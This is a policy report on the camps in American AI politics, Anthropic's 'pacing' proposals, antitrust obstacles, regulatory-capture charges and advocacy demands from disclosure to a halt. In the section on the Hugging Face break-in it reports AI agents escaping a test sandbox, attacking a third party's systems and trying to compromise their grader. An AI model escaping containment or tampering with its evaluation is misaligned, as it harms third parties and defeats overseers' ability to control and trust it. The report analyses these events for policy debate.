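# Political coalitions for safeguards against catastrophic risk from frontier AI

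## The camps in AI politics and what divides them

Governments have faced conflicting demands over advanced artificial intelligence since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some AI companies, researchers and advocacy groups want firms to keep developing the technology under binding rules to prevent catastrophe, with help for workers who lose out. Others want development to stop. Many investors and chip makers want it to go faster, with few new rules. Populists in both main American parties object above all to the people who control the technology. Much of the fight has taken place in the United States, in Congress, the state legislatures and the 2026 midterm elections.

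Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in late 2026, and the companies that train them. A law needs a more precise definition, and California adopted one in 2025. Its Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below this threshold, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California's legislators had foreseen that the definition would become outdated and told a state department to reconsider it every year from 2027.

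Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or damage on a national or global scale. The usual example is a model that gives a terrorist expert help in making a biological weapon. Other examples are large cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. SB 53 sets a fairly low threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Many researchers who use the phrase have in mind human extinction, which would kill roughly a hundred million times as many people as SB 53's threshold. People can therefore agree that catastrophic risk needs a law while thinking of very different events.

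A political coalition is a set of groups that back the same measure for different reasons, while the members of a camp share beliefs. Michel Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, writes that the AI camps also have their own events, funders and online forums. (Justen works for a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work.) A coalition does not need these. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, borrows the historian Thomas Sugrue's idea of an "unlikely coalition", which rests on shared stakes in a crisis. Tran's precedent is the United Packinghouse Workers of the 1940s, in which Black and white workers fought together for higher pay although employers had exploited the divisions between them.

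SB 53 is Tran's example from AI. People who worry about catastrophe got official recognition of the risk, critics of the industry got whistleblower protections, and those who want faster progress got lighter duties than in an earlier bill, plus a fund for public computing. Major companies still opposed the bill, though Anthropic endorsed it.

### Two maps of the field

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, sorts opinion on AI into three camps. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, an announcement for a discussion he moderated in November 2025, accelerationists see AI as a source of progress and growth, safetyists fear that it will escape human control, and sceptics distrust predictions of both salvation and doom, focusing on how AI worsens existing inequalities. In the abstract for a Harvard seminar, *Sorting through AI's Big Picture Possibilities*, Zittrain calls the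 scheme "a way I've been sorting views about AI". At the November discussion, audience members hummed for the camps they felt close to. A report of the event, almamater.at's *AI Triad*, noted some uncertainty and overlap.

The scheme helps show why these people talk past one another. Jason Crawford, who writes in favour of technological progress, speculated that AI could sustain economic growth of 20% a year. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund accepted much of Crawford's picture but replied that even a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe calls for precautions, as the same chance of a crash would before a flight. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejected the forecast as a starting point and objected that AI's present path concentrates power in a few giant companies.

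That answer also exposes a weakness in the scheme, which groups together people with different views. Tran counts Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among the sceptics because they hold that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet. A person can believe that without having a grievance about power, and vice versa. The safetyists' views vary just as much. McGrail asked only for disclosure, outside audits and testing before release for the moment, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist whom Tran puts among the safetyists, wrote in 2023 that "we need to shut it all down". Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, is hard to place. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* quotes him predicting the most radical transformation in human history and calling the heads of the leading AI firms the four horsemen of the apocalypse.

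Kate Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, draws a finer map, of American politics only. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, asks what each group believes and who pays for it, and arrives at six:

- The Tech Right has money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It expects abundance from AI and wants one federal law to override the laws of the states.
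- AI Safety draws on money from frontier companies, chiefly Anthropic, and wants binding rules for those companies now.
- The AI Populists have the support of tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They want to make the industry's political money toxic.
- AI Ethics concentrates on harms such as bias and discrimination. It has influence but spends nothing on elections.
- MAGA Populists are the part of Donald Trump's following that distrusts Big Tech.
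- Pragmatists, in Gage's words, "shape bill text, not campaigns".

Gage's map explains money and motive much better than Zittrain's. A public tracker of campaign spending sorts the AI committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Gage objects that these labels hide the factions, because "pro-safety" covers both AI Safety and the AI Populists, who object to who controls AI rather than to the technology itself. In the September 2026 version of *AI Factions*, Gage writes that the other five factions define themselves by their answer to "what is AI?", while the AI Populists define themselves by asking "who has power?"

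The six factions obscure the deepest disagreement among people who fear catastrophe. The AI Safety faction includes both Anthropic, which builds frontier models, and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants nobody to build them. Gage describes this as a dispute within one faction. To a legislator, the two sides look more like separate factions, because a strict testing law would give Anthropic's allies much of what they ask for and leave the institute's central demand unmet.

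### Four questions

Five camps are enough to capture these differences. This report uses "safeguards coalition" for the companies, researchers and groups that want frontier AI developed under binding rules against catastrophic risk, though they share no organisation or name. Halt advocates want governments to stop or ban frontier development until someone can show that it is safe. Accelerationists want AI as fast as possible, with few or no new rules specific to it. Populists see AI mainly as a conflict between ordinary people and a wealthy elite, and left-wing and right-wing populists differ enough to count as separate camps.

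| Camp | Will AI transform society? | Good if managed well? | Main danger | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards coalition | Yes | Yes | Mass-casualty misuse; loss of control | Governments, through binding rules and outside testing, while companies keep building |
| Halt advocates | Yes | Perhaps, but nobody yet knows how to manage it | Human extinction | Governments together, by ban or treaty |
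| Accelerationists | Yes, though many allies doubt it | Yes, with little management | Delay; defeat by China; rules that protect big firms | Companies and markets, under one light federal law |
| Left populists | Divided | Yes, under public control | Oligarchy, job loss, surveillance | Elected government, with public ownership or a public share of the gains |
| Right populists | Mostly yes | Doubtful | An unaccountable elite; harm to work, children and faith | Families, workers and states; for some, a national regulator |

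The safeguards coalition and the accelerationists agree that AI will transform society and that the result could be very good. They disagree about what might go wrong and who should prevent it. Halt advocates share the coalition's fears but not its confidence that anyone can build transformative AI safely today.

Some cells are less certain than others. The newsletter Slow Boring argues that there are only a handful of true accelerationists, and that the vast majority of people who deride the "doomers" doubt AI's power. Much of the left has had the same doubt. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, published in February 2026, collects examples, including the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, who calls AI "just a word guessing program". Transformer treats Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns of AI's dangers, as an exception. The doubt matters in practice because someone who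 thinks AI is a bubble and someone who expects it to replace most workers can both vote against a data centre, but are unlikely to agree on a law to support the unemployed.

Sanders also fits more than one row. His demands, as listed in The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, include a moratorium on new data centres, a one-time 50% tax on leading AI firms to feed a public wealth fund, a pause on advanced development until a federal regulator exists, and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans in every domain. The tax places him among the left populists, but any halt advocate could have proposed the ban.

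### The same words for different things

The camps look closer than they are because they use the same words to mean different things. Gage gives three examples. "Safety" means protection from extinction to the AI Safety faction, protection from bias and discrimination to AI Ethics, and protection of children to MAGA Populists. The Tech Right sees the word as a disguise for regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it should restrain. "Accountability" means testing a model's abilities and behaviour to AI Safety, and antitrust cases and subpoenas to the AI Populists. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses "democratize AI" to mean deregulating open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The AI Populists and the software organisation Mozilla use it to mean public ownership and access.

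A senator who promises accountability for AI companies could mean a laboratory test or a lawsuit to break the companies up. Appeals to China are also ambiguous. Justen points out that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", but one side uses that goal to justify strict controls on chip exports and the other to justify selling chips freely.

Jeffrey Snover, an engineer and a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, has the same complaint about "risk" and "harm", and proposes to sort disputes according to whether they stem from values, facts, or the method of interpreting the facts. This helps with some disputes more than others. Experiments can partly settle whether a model can assist in making a pathogen, which is a question of fact, but they can't settle whether a few companies should own the most powerful models, which is mostly a question of values.

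### How AI came to cut across the parties

Alliances in American technology policy went through three phases before AI, according to *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024). At first, large majorities of both "new Democrats" and free-market conservatives saw internet companies as the best of American enterprise. Then the parties took up more familiar positions, with the left in favour of privacy rules and net neutrality (the equal treatment of all internet traffic) and the right against interference with speech and business. In the third phase, as Big Tech grew and populism spread, senators began to work across party lines. Democrat Amy Klobuchar joined Republican Josh Hawley on antitrust, and Democrat Richard Blumenthal joined Republican Marsha Blackburn on children's online safety.

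In Mehlman and Perault's view, AI opened a fourth phase, in which people divided over whether they trusted government to write good rules for a new technology. Their best evidence comes from a British parliamentary inquiry. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder believes that AI will save the world, warned the inquiry that large AI companies might use speculative risks to win protection from competition. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that rarely agrees with Andreessen, gave much the same warning.

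The forecast has held up only in part. Mehlman and Perault expected some large companies to work with safety organisations, and Anthropic has done so. But the alliance between venture capitalists and the anti-monopoly left did not become the main one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium from a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set period. The Tech Right had wanted the moratorium, but Sanders and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren opposed it alongside Bannon and Hawley. Gage and Justen both call this alignment a horseshoe, because the two ends of the political spectrum nearly met.

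The NonZero Newsletter traces the split on the right to an old tension between free-market libertarians and conservatives who value tradition and distrust rapid change. Leicht makes a similar point in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, arguing that conservative commitments to small government, American jobs and strategic supremacy, along with suspicion of technology companies, do not all lead to the same AI policy. The left has disagreements too, although Leicht thought it had yet to face a question it struggled to answer. By August 2026, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, had ordered a one-year pause on new data centres and was under pressure from a progressive state senator who had called for a three-year pause, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). An older dispute on the left concerned the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for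 a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recall that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers on AI's existing harms, who thought the letter gave speculative risks too much attention.

Members of such alliances disagree about remedies. In September 2026, Sanders and Bannon both called for tighter control of AI at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology altogether.

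### People and companies that fit no single camp

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company with ties to two camps. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2026 that he hoped the field could agree on common limits (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But its president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman have given $25 million to Leading the Future, the accelerationists' main super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates).

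Altman's position has also changed over time, and The New York Times lists him as "shifted". He told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulation for powerful models, had softened his support by mid-2025, and publicly backed a slower pace in September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta warns against a few companies controlling AI, as a populist might, but he also makes the accelerationist argument that rules slowing American releases would give China the lead.

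Observers can disagree about which camp an organisation belongs to. Gage counts Alliance for a Better Future, which spent money on Republican Senate candidates in 2026, as an ally of the Tech Right. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls it socially conservative and quotes one of the group's advisers, Brad Littlejohn, who likens unconstrained AI development to a runaway train.

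Cruder labels are less accurate. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* puts Yudkowsky among the "doomers" with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, although Amodei runs a frontier company and Yudkowsky wants all such companies to stop. Yudkowsky used to think differently. Justen quotes him saying around 1998 that the "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, as fast as possible. In 2010 he introduced two founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the man who became their first major investor.

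## Why some AI companies ask to be regulated

Yudkowsky thinks frontier AI is so dangerous that everyone should stop building it. Amodei shares many of his fears but runs a company that builds frontier AI, and he wants governments to impose binding laws on that company and its rivals. He has defended this position in a series of essays, the most important of which date from June, September and November 2026.

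### The case for building it anyway

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) starts from the claim that abstaining from building AI would not help, because it would either deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His claim depends on rivals continuing regardless, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would still train models if Anthropic closed.

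Amodei also thinks that a careful company can change how the others behave. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this "Race to the Top" is supposed to work. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but it is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them.

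Leading by example has limited effect when caution puts a company at a disadvantage. Suppose two laboratories would both rather go slowly. If one slows down alone, it loses customers and investors to the other, so each has a reason to keep racing whatever the other does. A law that slows both of them removes that disadvantage. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about that gap, a laboratory that voluntarily waited half a year could lose its lead.

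The weak point of Anthropic's Race to the Top strategy is that it works best for the company in front, and being in front also speeds up the whole field. Amodei admits both points. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad deal if the best practices are still woefully inadequate. The strategy is worthwhile only if Anthropic's effect on its rivals' safety outweighs its effect on their speed, and I doubt anyone could measure that.

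For several years Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, rather than more demanding regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have required the wrong tests. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where 95% of the effort could go to requirements that hardly mattered while some of the biggest risks were left out. By the time he wrote the essay, he thought the risks were clear enough for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, on the model of aircraft certification.

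### The break-in at Hugging Face

In September Amodei went further and asked the whole industry to slow down. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He wrote that it had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Better evidence came in November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

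His other reason was an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped a closed environment while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, some 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to compromise the program that was grading them.

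Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei worried that a similar swarm with greater abilities might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own, and said that Anthropic had had similar but milder incidents.

The break-in also changed the politics, because it was an actual attack on a company, whereas warnings of extinction had required voters to imagine a future system. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how the news reached a public that was already angry, mostly about data centres. Many on the left had distrusted safety researchers, seeing them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies, and some had thought AI was fake. Sun gives Sanders much of the credit for changing their minds.

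Many people inside the companies already wanted a slower pace before Amodei's essay appeared. In a petition published on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In early September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Days later Axios ran the headline *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

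### Three steps, and a problem with antitrust law

"Pacing" means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says it does not mean halting training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

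His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. A model that could break into software at a certain success rate, for example, might have to pass specified alignment tests before development continued. The companies could also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.
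3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

The last step is the least developed. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause, and uses the SALT missile treaties as a model for limiting AI self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

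American competition law is an obstacle to the middle step. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. A good motive may not be a defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Holland & Knight's lawyers think a judge would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research in which each company sets its own timetable. In a footnote, Amodei suggested addressing the problem through government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

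Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the plan as "a cartel by any other name". Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint drew on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and he thinks the companies may not need a waiver for much of what they want.

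### Who agreed and who refused

The heads of three rival companies backed Amodei within two days. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, wrote simply, "Dario is right". The other two had reservations, which The Indian Express collected.

Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too, but he saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and he preferred his own company's plan for an industry-wide standards body. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control the result. He asked for room for open models, and for businesses to be able to build on their own knowledge without depending on any one supplier. Microsoft sells software and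 computing to those businesses, so it would gain from this arrangement.

Mark Zuckerberg refused to join calls for a coordinated approach, writing that each laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would". He argued that the market would be enough because people will not use an agent that ignores their instructions, and a company whose product causes harm faces liability. He also urged companies to devote most of their computing power to serving users, as Meta says it has promised to do, instead of racing towards self-improvement.

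Zuckerberg's argument works well when an agent deletes its owner's files. It works less well for the Hugging Face incident, in which the victim was a third party and no customer had reason to leave. It fails for a catastrophe, because the damages would exceed what any company could pay, and the threat of a lawsuit deters much less beyond that point. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

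### What the companies have done about evaluators

Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff members had received employee-like access. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

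Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Dave Karpf, a critic who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, predicted that such arrangements would fail. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers that bank supervisors matter because the government sends them and can punish the bank. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, and argues that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

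The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also describes personal and financial ties between Anthropic and its evaluators. It says that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. None of this shows that an evaluator has softened a finding, and METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's progress was not reassuring. But evaluators still need the companies' consent for access, which a law could change.

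### What each company wants from Washington

The companies' public statements differ more on federal law than their praise for Amodei's essay would suggest.

| Company | Federal rules | A coordinated slowdown | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Binding tests, power to block models, limits on self-improvement; states free to go further in most areas | Yes, preferably by law | Should be compulsory |
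| OpenAI | A consistent federal framework; open to compulsory testing, depending on its form | Yes, without waiting for Congress | Has admitted four organisations |
| Google DeepMind | A standards body that works with federal agencies and national laboratories | Supports the direction | The standards body would develop the tests |
| Microsoft | Mechanisms with broad representation and room for open models | Supports the aim | Supports them |
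| Meta | Stresses existing liability and each company's own responsibility | No | Best practice; wants more and more varied evaluators |

Anthropic has the most detailed position. In November Amodei asked Congress for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a power to control the pace of development. He wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits.

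OpenAI's position is less clear. Altman told reporters at Congress that he was open to mandatory testing before release but that the "right version matters a lot", according to notes Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*. Axios had already observed in *AI's manifesto war* that he was trying to take both sides of the divide. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman jointly called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

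Brockman's donations to the accelerationists' super PAC are personal and not evidence of OpenAI's official policy. They seem to conflict with the joint essay, though a person could consistently want strict limits on superintelligence and very few rules for weaker AI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

To Vima reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal adviser to Trump, accuses Anthropic's leaders of running a "regulatory capture agenda". When Amodei called for pacing, Sacks replied that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to agree not to build it. He said that demanding one's preferred regulations first would look like blackmail.

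The accusation draws on the work of the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established firm while costing each customer a few dollars, so only the firms lobby. One of his examples was the weight limits American states placed on lorries in the 1930s, which he linked to the interests of the railways.

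Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added in 1983 that such laws often need two kinds of supporter. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists wanted for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. In the AI version of his argument, safety researchers are the Baptists and the frontier companies are the bootleggers.

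Sincerity is therefore a weak defence against the charge of capture. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July petition, says everyone he knows who signed it meant it. He attributes some of the suspicion to fear that the danger might be real (O'Callahan (2026), *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). The signers may well be sincere, but so were Yandle's Baptists. To show capture, Sacks would have to show that the companies want the rules, that the rules hurt their competitors more than themselves, and that the public gets little in return.

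Only some of the industry wants the rules. Anthropic supports them, and OpenAI wants a version of them. Meta rejects a coordinated slowdown, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, urged Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026. This split rules out the simplest version of Stigler's theory, in which an industry writes its own rules, but one part of the industry may still be using regulation against another.

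The effect on competitors depends on whom the rules cover. The American Conservative warns that heavy regulation would destroy new companies before they can grow. Yet the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A failed bill in Utah used the same threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Under these thresholds, neither start-ups that build products on other companies' models nor most university laboratories would have any duties.

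The companies that might lose are those trying to join the frontier. Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, could easily afford a billion-dollar evaluation contract, but the same contract could ruin a challenger. Legislators may also have to lower the threshold, or measure something else, to keep covering the most capable models, since Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. A lower threshold would cover smaller companies, which would strengthen the objection.

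Sacks also fears that the campaign will end in a ban on open models. Anthropic says it has never advocated one, but a rule that lets the government reverse a release is much harder on developers of open models, who cannot recall what others have downloaded. Amodei supports tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Both measures would hurt Chinese developers of cheap open models, who are some of Anthropic's most important competitors, and would do little harm to Anthropic. He has a national-security argument for them, but they fit Stigler's theory better than the testing rules do. The antitrust waiver does too, since companies in a cartel also seek to restrict output by agreement.

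### Have the companies backed rules that hurt them?

Some of the regulation Anthropic asks for would hurt its own business. A government with the power to block dangerous models could use it to block Claude. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, which would most disadvantage whichever company had the best model. He also opposes any weakening of liability, whereas a company seeking regulatory capture would surely have tried to get weaker liability in exchange for its support.

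Anthropic has slowed its own AI development without a law requiring it to. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Earlier in the year it held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei says probably lost it much of its lead. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks.

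Sceptics find these sacrifices small and hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. An index was adding the stock that day, which may explain some of the rise. But Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month, and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

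Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, far short of the 90 it asks Congress to impose on everyone. Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, was almost speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. On that assumption, the waiting periods would add 12 weeks in total. Amodei's own theory predicts the gap between the two periods, since a company that waits alone is at a disadvantage, but one would also expect it from a company that prefers talking about restraint to practising it.

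In October the press obtained a more damaging document, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, judged it similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. The draft would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later Amodei published his case for a federal floor.

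The draft is awkward for Anthropic, but it also weakens Sacks's theory, because a company trying to crush smaller competitors with regulation has little reason to propose lighter regulation than what was already before Congress. The draft fits Karpf's objection much better. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf argues that a company in that position will support rules until they get in its way, so it should not draft them. He goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since both pacing essays ask for laws, but his conclusion does not depend on that claim. Sacks wants the government to ignore Anthropic's proposals and regulate less, while Karpf wants it to stop taking drafts from the industry and use the enforcement powers it already has.

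## Researchers and advocacy groups, from disclosure rules to a halt

Legislators who take Karpf's advice and refuse drafts from the industry can get them from several nonprofit groups that have spent years writing AI rules. Some of the best-known scientists in the field support these groups. The groups mostly share Amodei's fears, but their demands range from published safety plans to a worldwide halt.

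| Demand | What it would mean for a company | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Encode |
| Mandatory testing | Submit models to outside tests before release | Center for AI Safety |
| Licensing | Get permission before developing the most capable models | Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, in 2024 |
| Pacing | Improve models slowly enough for safety work to keep up | Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic |
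| Ban on superintelligence | Build nothing more capable than humans until scientists and the public agree to it | Future of Life Institute; ControlAI; Bengio and Hinton, since 2025 |
| Indefinite halt | Stop advancing general-purpose AI until someone can show that it is safe | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); PauseAI |

Encode, which began as a student group, co-sponsored California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, run by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, takes a position between disclosure rules and mandatory testing. In October 2024 it helped organise a letter asking Congress to give a permanent legal basis to the government's AI Safety Institute, which tested models with the companies' consent. The Center for AI Safety went further that year when its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

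In early 2026, Amodei still wanted to start with disclosure rules, so that legislators would have evidence for stricter laws later. But he also expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, and as Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* pointed out, that leaves governments very little time to pass those stricter laws.

Bengio and Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, have made stronger demands as models have improved. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, they and their co-authors wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable models and to halt development if worrying abilities appeared. Both called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025. By late 2026 Hinton was warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, which also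 gives his estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

Bengio now comes close to asking for a halt. He told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that the urgent task was to stop advancing towards more capable systems. He objects that most computing power goes into training future models when it could be running existing ones for society's benefit. But he did not specify how a slowdown should work, and he still wants to build AI through LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, which is trying to develop systems that are safe by design.

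ControlAI and MIRI have the most far-reaching proposals. ControlAI wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence by law. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, has also proposed an international consortium that alone could do the most dangerous research, under limits on computing power. MIRI wants the United States and China to lead an agreement that would move AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. A hostile opinion piece in The Dossier calls this a permanent lid on innovation. MIRI presents it as a way to prevent the *premature* creation of superintelligence, though a ban with no agreed test for lifting it could last a very long time.

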